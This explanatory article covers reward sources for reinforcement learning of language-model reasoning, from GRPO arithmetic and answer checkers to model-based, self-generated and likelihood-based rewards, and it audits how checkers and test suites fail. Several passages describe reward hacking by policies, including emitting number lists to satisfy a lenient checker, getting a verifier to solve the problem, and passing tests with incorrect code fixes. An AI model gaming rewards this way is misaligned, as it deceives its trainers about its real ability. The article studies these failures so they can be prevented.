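# Rule-based, model-based and self-generated rewards in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

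## How a reward trains a language model to reason

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, receives a score called the reward, and is adjusted so that attempts like its high-scoring ones become more likely. Language models are first trained on existing text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This makes them fluent and teaches them a good deal of mathematics and programming, but it doesn't include checking whether their own solutions to problems are right. Reinforcement learning adds this check by grading solutions the model writes and using the grades to adjust the model.

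The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained on problems with known answers, without worked solutions to copy. The reward depended only on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that during training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps.

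What the model learns depends on where the reward comes from, because nothing else in this kind of training separates good responses from bad ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sorts the sources into three families: fixed rules, separate learned models, and the model's own outputs. The exact boundaries between these families take some care to define. The rest of the training setup is much the same for all three.

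### One training step

Suppose a cyclist rides 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 20 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole trip? The ride out takes 2 hours and the ride back takes 3, so the cyclist covers 120 km in 5 hours, an average of 24 km/h. An easy mistake is to average the two speeds, which gives 25 km/h.

The training set stores the problem with its reference answer, 24. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes several complete responses to the problem, called rollouts. Suppose it writes eight. The rollouts differ because the policy picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. Suppose two end in 24, five end in 25, and one ends in 50, the sum of the two speeds. A small program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 to the two rollouts that match and 0 to the other six. The training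 algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the two successful rollouts slightly more probable in the places where they occurred, and the tokens of the other six slightly less. In the next step, the updated policy answers new problems.

In practice, each training step covers many problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 512 responses per step of up to 32,768 tokens each (later 65,536). Generating this text takes a large share of the training compute, as *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) points out, so it matters how much of it the policy can learn from.

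### The advantage

How strongly should each rollout count? The usual answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same problem and computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$. In the cyclist group the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around that mean: two of them lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so it is $\sqrt{(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8} = 0.433$. Each rollout that reached 24 therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight inside the root, as Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, does; the values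 then become +1.62 and −0.54.)

The advantage works as a weight. Leaving aside some safeguards, the update for one problem with $G$ rollouts is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is a rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that rollout. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the policy along that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. One of the safeguards is clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. With the common setting of 20%, a token that started at a probability of 0.01 earns credit only up to 0.012, by the arithmetic in *DAPO* (2025), an open training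 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

Some consequences of the formula matter for every kind of reward. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so here two advantages of +1.73 cancel six of −0.58. Successes also count for more when they are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives that, when rewards take two values, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong rollouts to correct ones. A lone success among eight rollouts gets +2.65, while each of six successes gets only +0.58. Finally, the absolute size of the reward has no effect. *DAPO* gives a wrong answer −1 where DeepSeek gives it 0, yet the advantages are identical, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant offset and dividing by its standard deviation removes the scale.

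Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable because it shifts weight toward problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean and would give the cyclist rollouts +0.75 and −0.25. They calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, the division raises these problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

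GRPO omits the value network used by an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). That network, usually about as large as the policy, learns to predict the future reward from each point in a response. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline, which saves the memory and computation a second network would need.

### Groups with identical rewards

Suppose all eight rollouts end in 25, so every reward is 0. The mean and standard deviation are then also 0, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update is then exactly zero. The same happens when all eight rollouts are correct. According to an identity from Bay and Yearick, the GRPO update for rewards of 0 and 1 equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient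 of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly. It is 0.433 for the cyclist group and 0 for a unanimous group.

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the rollouts in a group of $G$ are all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, that is about 10% at a success rate of one in four and 66% at one in twenty. In practice, many rollouts are wasted on such groups. Koyluoglu ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B, before any of this training, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems. It was right every time or never on 51.4% of them. For Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight that were all correct or all wrong at 44%.

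*DAPO* deals with this by generating extra groups and discarding those whose responses all receive the same reward, until the batch is full. Adding this filter to its other changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. Generating the discarded rollouts still costs money. Koyluoglu instead predicts before generation which problems will produce both right and wrong responses, and reports that *DAPO* needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Neither method helps the policy learn from a problem it never solves. Identical rewards don't always reflect a problem's difficulty, because a grader that rejects every response, including the right ones, also leaves the group with no learning signal.

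### Holding the policy near its starting point

Many training runs add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training:

$$J(\theta) = \text{average reward} - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). The trend has been to weaken the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* dropped the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning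 to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets $\beta$ to zero, because the penalty limits the exploration that finds new strategies. Weakening or removing the penalty, however, leaves less to keep the policy from exploiting a flawed reward.

### One reward at the end, or one for each step

So far each rollout has received a single reward for its final answer. This is called an outcome reward, and it does not distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. For example, one of the five rollouts that ended in 25 might correctly calculate that the ride out takes 2 hours and the ride back takes 3, then average the two speeds without using either result. GRPO gives every token in that rollout the same advantage, −0.58, so it makes the two correct steps less likely along with the wrong one. Similarly, if a rollout makes a false start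 before reaching 24, the tokens in the false start also get an advantage of +1.73, which makes them more likely.

The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of a response deserve credit or blame for its reward. It gets harder as responses get longer, because an outcome reward gives the whole response a single number. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Outcome rewards still work because training averages over many rollouts. Sound steps appear more often in successful responses than in failed ones, and this difference accumulates over thousands of groups of rollouts, so training needs many samples.

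A step reward, also called a process reward, grades each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* describes how to use it in GRPO. The algorithm normalizes all the step rewards in the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and every later one. If half of all steps in the cyclist group are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right step counts +1 and a wrong one −1. For the rollout that went right, right, wrong, the tokens of the first step get an advantage of +1, those of the second get 0, and those of the third get −1. Only the wrong step is now penalized, but the second step gets no credit even though it was right, because the third step's −1 cancels its +1.

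Those steps cannot be graded against a stored final answer, so the grader is often another learned model. Bista warns that such a model may reward steps that only look plausible, so that the policy learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### When the reward is wrong

A grader can make two kinds of error. Suppose the checking program compares characters, and one of the two successful rollouts writes its answer as "24.0". The program finds no match with "24" and returns 0. This is a false negative, a correct response that gets no reward. Someone might fix this by having the program accept any response that contains "24". Then a rollout that mentions 24 in passing but concludes with 25 gets a reward of 1. This is a false positive, a wrong response that gets rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses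 that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects.

Because advantages are computed by comparing rollouts within the group, either error changes the other rollouts' advantages too. If the grader rejects the "24.0" rollout, only one of the eight has a reward, and the rejected rollout gets an advantage of −0.38, so training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. If the grader instead accepts both correct rollouts and one of those that concluded 25, all three get +1.29. Training then encourages the mistake as much as the correct answers, whose advantage has fallen from 1.73.

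Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its measured reward without getting better at the intended task. The repaired program makes this easy because it accepts a rollout that ends with "20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26", which contains the right characters. The same trick works on any problem whose answer is a smallish whole number. If one such list appears in a group of eight rollouts and the other seven are genuine but wrong attempts, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group that size, and lists become more common. After enough steps, the average reward may be high even though the policy has stopped calculating speeds. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives; the harm depends on the kind of error as well as its rate.

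Whether a reward counts as an error also depends on what the designer wanted. A rollout might take the midpoint, 25, and subtract 1 "because the slow part lasts longer". It arrives at 24, so answer matching gives it full reward. That reward is correct if the goal was a right final answer, but it is also a false positive if the goal was valid reasoning.

### Three ways to grade the same problem

The cyclist problem can illustrate all three reward sources. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program that extracts the final number from each rollout and returns 1 if it equals 24 and 0 otherwise. A model-based reward comes from a separate learned model that reads the response and returns a score such as 0.9 or a verdict such as "correct". A self-reward comes from the policy's own outputs. One common version ignores the reference answer and gives 1 to every rollout whose answer matches the group's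 most frequent one.

The most frequent answer in this group is 25, which is wrong. GRPO processes rewards based on that answer like any others, so the five rollouts that answered 25 each get an advantage of +0.77, and the two that gave the correct answer, 24, each get −1.29.

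## What separates the three families

A majority vote and an answer-matching program push the cyclist policy in opposite directions, although both score the same eight final answers. Pan and colleagues define the families by where the score comes from. A rule-based reward comes from handcrafted heuristics, such as exact answer matching, logical consistency checks or syntax tests. A model-based reward comes from a function trained to predict scores that represent human preferences or task-specific quality. In self-reward, the policy improves by using its own feedback, without additional rules or external models.

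They describe the three as complementary. Rules provide a robust foundation, learned models capture qualities that are hard to encode by hand, and self-reward offers a way to scale up without outside supervision. They also rate the trade-offs:

| Property | Rule-based | Model-based | Self-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation cost | Low | High | Low |
| Density of the signal | Low | High | Medium |
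| Risk of reward hacking | Low | Medium | High |
| Generalization to unfamiliar data | Medium | High | Low |
| Scalability | High | Medium | High |

Model-based rewards rate high on density, the amount of feedback each response receives, because a learned model can score every step or token. They rate only medium on scalability because the reward model needs retraining as the policy improves. Their high rating for generalization is based on models that write out an assessment of each step, which Pan and colleagues consider transferable across domains. Self-reward rates high on hacking risk because errors compound from one round to the next, and because some apparent gains may come from test questions that leaked into the training data.

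### Three questions that sort a reward

Taken literally, these definitions exclude one of the survey's own examples, majority voting, because it needs a program to extract the final answers and decide which ones match, and that program is an additional rule. The results table in *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) even lists a majority-vote method as having a rule-based verifier. It works better to ask three separate questions about a reward than to give it a single label.

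The three families differ in what computes the reward, which can be a fixed program, a separate learned model or the policy itself. Their names mostly indicate which.

The three families differ in the trusted material they need, meaning information from outside the training loop that helps tell good responses from bad ones. Answer matching needs a reference answer for every problem, and code checking needs unit tests. A reward model for helpfulness needs human preferences during its own training, but no further trusted material when it scores responses. A majority vote among the model's own answers needs no trusted material, so it can reward a wrong answer if that answer is the most common one.

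The three families differ in whether the scorer changes as the policy trains. An answer-matching program scores a given answer to a problem the same way throughout training, and a learned reward model stays fixed unless someone retrains it. The policy's own confidence shifts with every update, so when it serves as the reward, a rising score may reflect better answers or just a more confident policy.

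### Cases on the border

Some verifiers are learned models that read a response and decide whether its answer is equivalent to the reference answer. They need the same trusted material as answer matching, but a learned model computes the reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one as a baseline, with 1.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned on data from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates automatic checkers from learned reward models and allows a reward model to take the reference answer as an input, which makes the trained verifier model-based. This classification also fits the way the verifier can fail, which isn't possible for a program that compares two numbers. In experiments that *NOVER* (2025) describes, a policy learned to sketch the first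 steps and ask the verifier to finish the calculation, and the verifier solved the problem and then gave the reward.

Next, suppose a developer freezes a copy of the policy before training and prompts it to grade rollouts. After the first update to the policy, the grader is a separate learned model, although the setup looks like self-reward at the start, when the two are identical. The grader needs no trusted answers and never changes. Updates to the policy can't make it more lenient, but the policy can still learn to produce responses that it wrongly rewards. The copy also keeps the policy's original weaknesses, so if it tends to average the two speeds, it will probably accept 25.

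A frozen copy can also become outdated as the policy changes. *NOVER* reports evidence of this from a related setup, in which a copy of the policy measures how likely the reference answer is after each rollout's reasoning. Without updates to the copy, some runs produced long, garbled text, and others cut the reasoning to little more than a keyword. Updating the copy slowly, by blending in a tenth of the current policy every 100 steps, greatly reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. When the method also gave a bonus for short, effective reasoning and no reward for badly formatted responses, training stayed stable for over 200,000 steps.

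The hardest case is the implicit reward from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely, relative to a fixed reference model, and the rejected one less likely. The trained model then contains a reward that anyone can read off:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

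Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If the DPO model gives a response four times the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14. The reward is also a sum over tokens, so each token gets a score without any step labels.

Pan and colleagues discuss this reward under model-based design and write that it differs from self-reward because it derives from a reference model, not from the policy's own outputs. Yet they cite the same method that uses it both there and in their section on self-reward. Liu and colleagues class it as a reward model that outputs only a number.

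A DPO-style reward is based on the ratio of one model's probabilities to a reference model's, and its family depends on which model is in the numerator. Some developers train a DPO model first and then use it to score a different policy. This reward is model-based because a separate model, trained on human preferences and then kept fixed, computes it. Other methods put the current policy in the numerator, which makes the reward self-generated. The reward then changes with every update, and Pan and colleagues warn that this ties it to the policy's own probabilities, which may be poor.

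### Rewarding the likelihood of the reference answer

Four methods from 2025 combine answers to the three questions in a way that none of the survey's families covers. They reward the policy for reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The policy writes its reasoning and a final answer as usual. The training code then replaces that answer with the reference answer and runs the policy once over the text to get the probability it assigns to each inserted token. In the cyclist example, the policy might give "24" a probability of 0.9 after reasoning that reaches 120 km in 5 hours, but only 0.02 after reasoning that averages the two speeds. No program or judge has to decide whether an answer is correct, and *NOVER* reports that the extra pass takes only about 5% of training time.

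The policy computes this reward, so the scorer changes with the policy, as in self-reward. But the reward also needs a reference answer for every problem, as answer matching does. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, call such methods a middle ground. *NOVER* argues that the policy is not both athlete and referee, because the reference answer sets the standard. This is largely right, since a policy that is sure of 25 when the reference answer is 24 gets almost no reward, whereas a reward for confidence in its own answer would be high. Still, the policy could raise its reward by learning to write 24 after bad reasoning.

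The simplest version is VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues. For a problem $x$, reasoning $z$ and reference answer $y^*$, the reward is the probability of the whole answer:

$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

This has an exact relation to answer matching. Suppose a program gives 1 only when the sampled answer $y$ is identical to $y^*$. Its average reward after a given piece of reasoning is

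$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

So VeriFree optimizes the same quantity with less noise. After reasoning that gives "24" a probability of 0.9, answer matching returns 1 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time, while VeriFree always returns 0.9. The update has two parts:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x) + R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

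The first part makes good reasoning more likely. Its advantage $A_i$ is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts in its group, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The second part teaches the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. This weighting limits how much the policy learns to write right answers after bad reasoning, because a rollout that gives "24" a probability of 0.02 has a weight of only 0.02.

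Zhou and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the trained verifier. On the smaller models, the two methods were within half a point of each other. VeriFree therefore roughly matched a learned verifier without having to run one, but the training questions all had answers of fewer than seven tokens.

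The equivalence with answer matching also holds only for an exact match. A policy that prefers to write "24.0" gives the string "24" a low probability, so it receives a low reward even when its answer is correct. This is a milder form of the false negative from the character-comparing program. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that it is hard to remove because the reward would have to add up the probabilities of every acceptable answer, and these usually can't all be listed. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a checker has the advantage wherever a good checker exists. The harm seems small on mathematics problems with short answers, since accuracy improved only slightly when Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the training data.

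Open-ended questions leave more room for different wordings, and Huang and colleagues find that these methods overfit to the reference wording. DARL adds a small bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference answer. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 50.0% to 51.3% for a Qwen model and from 38.1% to 38.2% for a Llama model. The bonus relies on the assumption that an answer with a similar probability is also correct. If the reference answer is 24 and the policy gives 25 a slightly lower probability, it could earn the bonus by incorrectly answering 25.

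### Why long answers break the probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the policy gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59. A 500-token answer, about the length of a written proof, has a probability of about 10⁻²³. A reward that small produces almost no update in VeriFree. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, could in principle restore the scale, but tiny differences in probability per token would then dominate. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.91 makes a 500-token answer about 250 times as likely, so one slightly better rollout would receive nearly all the credit.

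RLPR replaces the product with the mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 at either length. Yu and colleagues compare two three-token answers with probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The product is five times as large for the second answer, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, without a seven-token limit. Its score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, rose from 41.4% to 55.4% with the mean-based reward but fell to 33.5% with a reward based on the product.

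RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. GRPO cancels the subtraction, as it does any constant offset, so only the cutoff matters. It gives the same zero reward to all reasoning that makes the answer less likely. Removing the whole step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. RLPR also drops problems whose rewards vary less than a moving threshold, since they carry little signal. A filter for identical rewards would catch almost nothing, because mean probabilities are almost never identical.

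The RLPR model averaged 53.6% across seven benchmarks, against 52.6% with a rule-based reward and 52.0% with a trained verifier. The advantage is modest, but it shows that the method doesn't need a checker.

*NOVER* starts from perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and higher values mean less certainty. *NOVER* adjusts perplexity for the length of the reasoning and keeps only the ranking of rollouts within the group. For tasks with objectively correct answers, the best rollout gets 1 and the rest get 0. This avoids tiny rewards, but the best of eight wrong rollouts gets the same full reward as a correct one.

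The remaining option is to take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. At 0.9 per token, the log-probability is −0.5 for 5 tokens and −53 for 500, so the reward stays usable at both lengths. JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, builds on this. Its goal is to raise the log-probability of the reference answer averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so JEPO raises a lower bound estimated from $n$ rollouts:

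$$\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

Taking the logarithm before or after averaging changes which rollouts count most. Suppose one rollout gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives −3.5, which mostly reflects the low one, while taking the logarithm of their average gives −0.8, which mostly reflects the high one. The bound gets closer to the true goal as $n$ grows.

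Logarithms also have a drawback, because the basic log-probability update gives a weight of 1 to the part that teaches the reference answer, however poor the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this trains models to write correct answers after incorrect reasoning. Tang and colleagues found that a large weight on this part led to overfitting on short mathematics answers, so they reduced it to 0.01 or less. On long proofs, a weight of about 1 worked better.

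### The case for log-probability

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards under matching conditions. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers (MATH and DeepScaleR) and two sets with mostly long answers (proofs from NuminaMath and general instructions from Alpaca). They conclude that log-probability is the only reward that works well in every setting.

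On short answers, the result depends on how the trained model picks its tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling picks tokens at random, as in training. Two of the four short-answer comparisons show the pattern:

| | Answer matching | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on MATH, greedy accuracy | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
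| Llama on MATH, sampled accuracy | 41.4% | 41.4% | 38.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama on MATH, perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen on DeepScaleR, greedy accuracy | 38.3% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen on DeepScaleR, sampled accuracy | 38.6% | 36.8% | 28.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen on DeepScaleR, perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With greedy decoding, the log-probability and answer-matching rewards score nearly the same. With sampling, log-probability scores 7 points lower than answer matching in one case and 13 lower in the other. It does better on perplexity, measured here on the reference answer. The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy that gives the right answer almost no chance, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues value this because the model is less often confidently wrong, but spreading probability this way also makes the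 model more likely to pick a wrong answer when it samples.

On long answers, the plain probability reward failed, as the arithmetic predicts. The Qwen model's perplexity on proofs stayed at 3.27, while the log-probability reward lowered it to 2.77. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the reference proof directly without reasoning first, also reached 2.77. The scores matched because the model's reasoning under the log-probability reward shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, which is only the formatting, so the training had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. RLPR's version, the mean token probability, reached 2.78 with similarly short reasoning, so the long-answer results are much stronger evidence against the plain probability than against RLPR's version.

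Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, which would push the policy toward shorter reasoning from the start. Penalties for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the results worse.

Tang and colleagues found that JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning on long proofs, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that those runs were about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so reasoning may begin to help only with far more training. Both teams judged the long-answer results by the probability the model assigned to the reference text, and neither checked whether the proofs it wrote were correct.

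## Rule-based rewards

A rule-based reward uses a fixed program to check whether a response is correct, whereas a reward based on the probability of the reference answer does not require this check. Researchers call training on rule-based rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* replaced the learned reward model of earlier recipes with a program that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other. The size of the reward sets how much correctness counts against the KL penalty. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains on grade-school mathematics problems were modest. The model with 8 billion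 parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. Other researchers had already used answer matching to train models on mathematics alone before the method had this name.

### Checking a final answer

Suppose the cyclist problem has a second question: what fraction of the total distance is the ride out? The ride out is 60 km of the 120 km total, so the reference answer is 1/2. Three rollouts end with "1/2", "0.5" and "one half". All three are correct, but how the checker works determines which of them earn the reward.

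The checker first extracts the final answer. Usually the prompt tells the policy to put its answer in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags, and the checker reads only that place (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*). For grade-school problems, *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the response as the answer.

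The checker then normalizes the answer, removing differences in writing that don't affect the meaning. It might delete spaces, dollar signs and a final period. Models write most mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language with several commands for the same thing, so the checker might also rewrite `\dfrac{1}{2}` as `\frac{1}{2}`, which displays one half at a different size.

Finally, the checker tests whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. A string comparison accepts only identical characters. A numeric comparison turns both answers into decimals and accepts a small difference, the tolerance. A symbolic comparison reads both as algebra, subtracts one from the other and accepts if the result simplifies to zero, so it can match $x(x+1)$ with $x^2+x$. With 1/2 as the reference, the three comparisons give different verdicts:

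| Answer | String | Numeric, tolerance 0.01% | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.5 | reject | accept | accept |
| one half | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.50004 (wrong) | reject | accept | reject |

The numeric column applies only if the program can evaluate a fraction. None of the three comparisons handles "one half", because a parser either fails on the words or reads them as unknown variables. A developer can add a rule for that phrase, but "half of it" would need another. Many checkers try the comparisons in turn and accept an answer if any of them succeeds, so they accept 0.5 but also 0.50004.

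How a checker extracts the answer from a response matters as much as how it compares that answer with the correct one. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote checkers containing common programming mistakes and ran them on generated responses to simple arithmetic problems. A checker that took the first number anywhere in the response accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a tighter numeric comparison reduced it to zero. Ray also tested Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker from Hugging Face. It accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected those ten but could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

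### An audit of four answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures how often real checkers reject a correct answer, without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, such as adding a space or changing a fraction to a decimal. Any rejection of such a rewrite was a false negative. Other rewrites changed the meaning, so accepting one was a false positive. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

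| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | 100% |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The second checker was right whenever it returned a verdict, but it failed to process 12.7% of the rewrites. If the training code treats a missing verdict as 0, each of these failures also becomes a false negative.

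Most errors had trivial causes. Both settings of Math-Verify accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same text followed by a period. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures with the LaTeX setting. The string normalizer rejected 25.4% of rewrites in the category that includes changing 1/2 to 0.5, and the plain-expression setting rejected 19.1%.

The ranking gives limited information because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answers it is meant to handle. The string normalizer's 95.2% excludes its rejections of every rewrite of a set and every unreduced fraction. About half of the rewrites for the LaTeX setting were changes to whitespace and punctuation, which no policy makes at that rate. The audit shows that the choice of settings can decide whether a correct answer earns a reward, but it doesn't estimate how many rewards a training run would lose. For actual model responses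 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule checker that rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones.

Xin found one kind of false positive, in the checker that combines three comparisons. This checker uses a relative tolerance of 0.01%, which allows an error of 0.0024 for a reference answer of 24 but an error of 1 for a reference answer of 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upward. This tolerance is too loose for counting problems, where being off by one is a common mistake.

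### Running code against tests

For a programming problem, the checker extracts the code from the response, runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Cheng and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if every test passes. If the expected output is the number 0.5, a Python program that returns 1/2 passes, because Python evaluates 1/2 to 0.5, but a program that returns the text "one half" fails. When programs print their answers as text, Cheng and colleagues use a looser comparison that allows for differences in formatting and rounding.

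A program that passes every test can still be wrong on untested inputs. Suppose a function must take the speeds $a$ and $b$ on two legs of equal length and return the average speed. The right formula is $2ab/(a+b)$. If the only test uses speeds of 40 and 40, the wrong formula $(a+b)/2$ also passes, since both give 40. Adding a test with 30 and 20 rules out the wrong formula, which gives 25 instead of 24, but not a program that returns 24 for those two speeds and uses the wrong formula for all others.

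Good tests therefore take work to build. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public and had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded tests that correct past submissions failed and selected tests that exposed the flaws in incorrect ones. This filtering requires human submissions already known to be right or wrong.

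Audits of existing test suites find many gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, an older set of programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. They also summarize *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which examined MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the base-model samples that extended tests rejected. Only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong programs, so the extended tests also rejected some correct ones.

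Larger software tasks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs and runs tests on the result. In an audit by Rajan that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures measure how many tasks can be exploited, but not how often a policy would find the exploits during training. Having a language model write more tests isn't a simple remedy, because in the same audit 61.9% of the model-written tests for repairing the suites were defective and rejected the correct fix.

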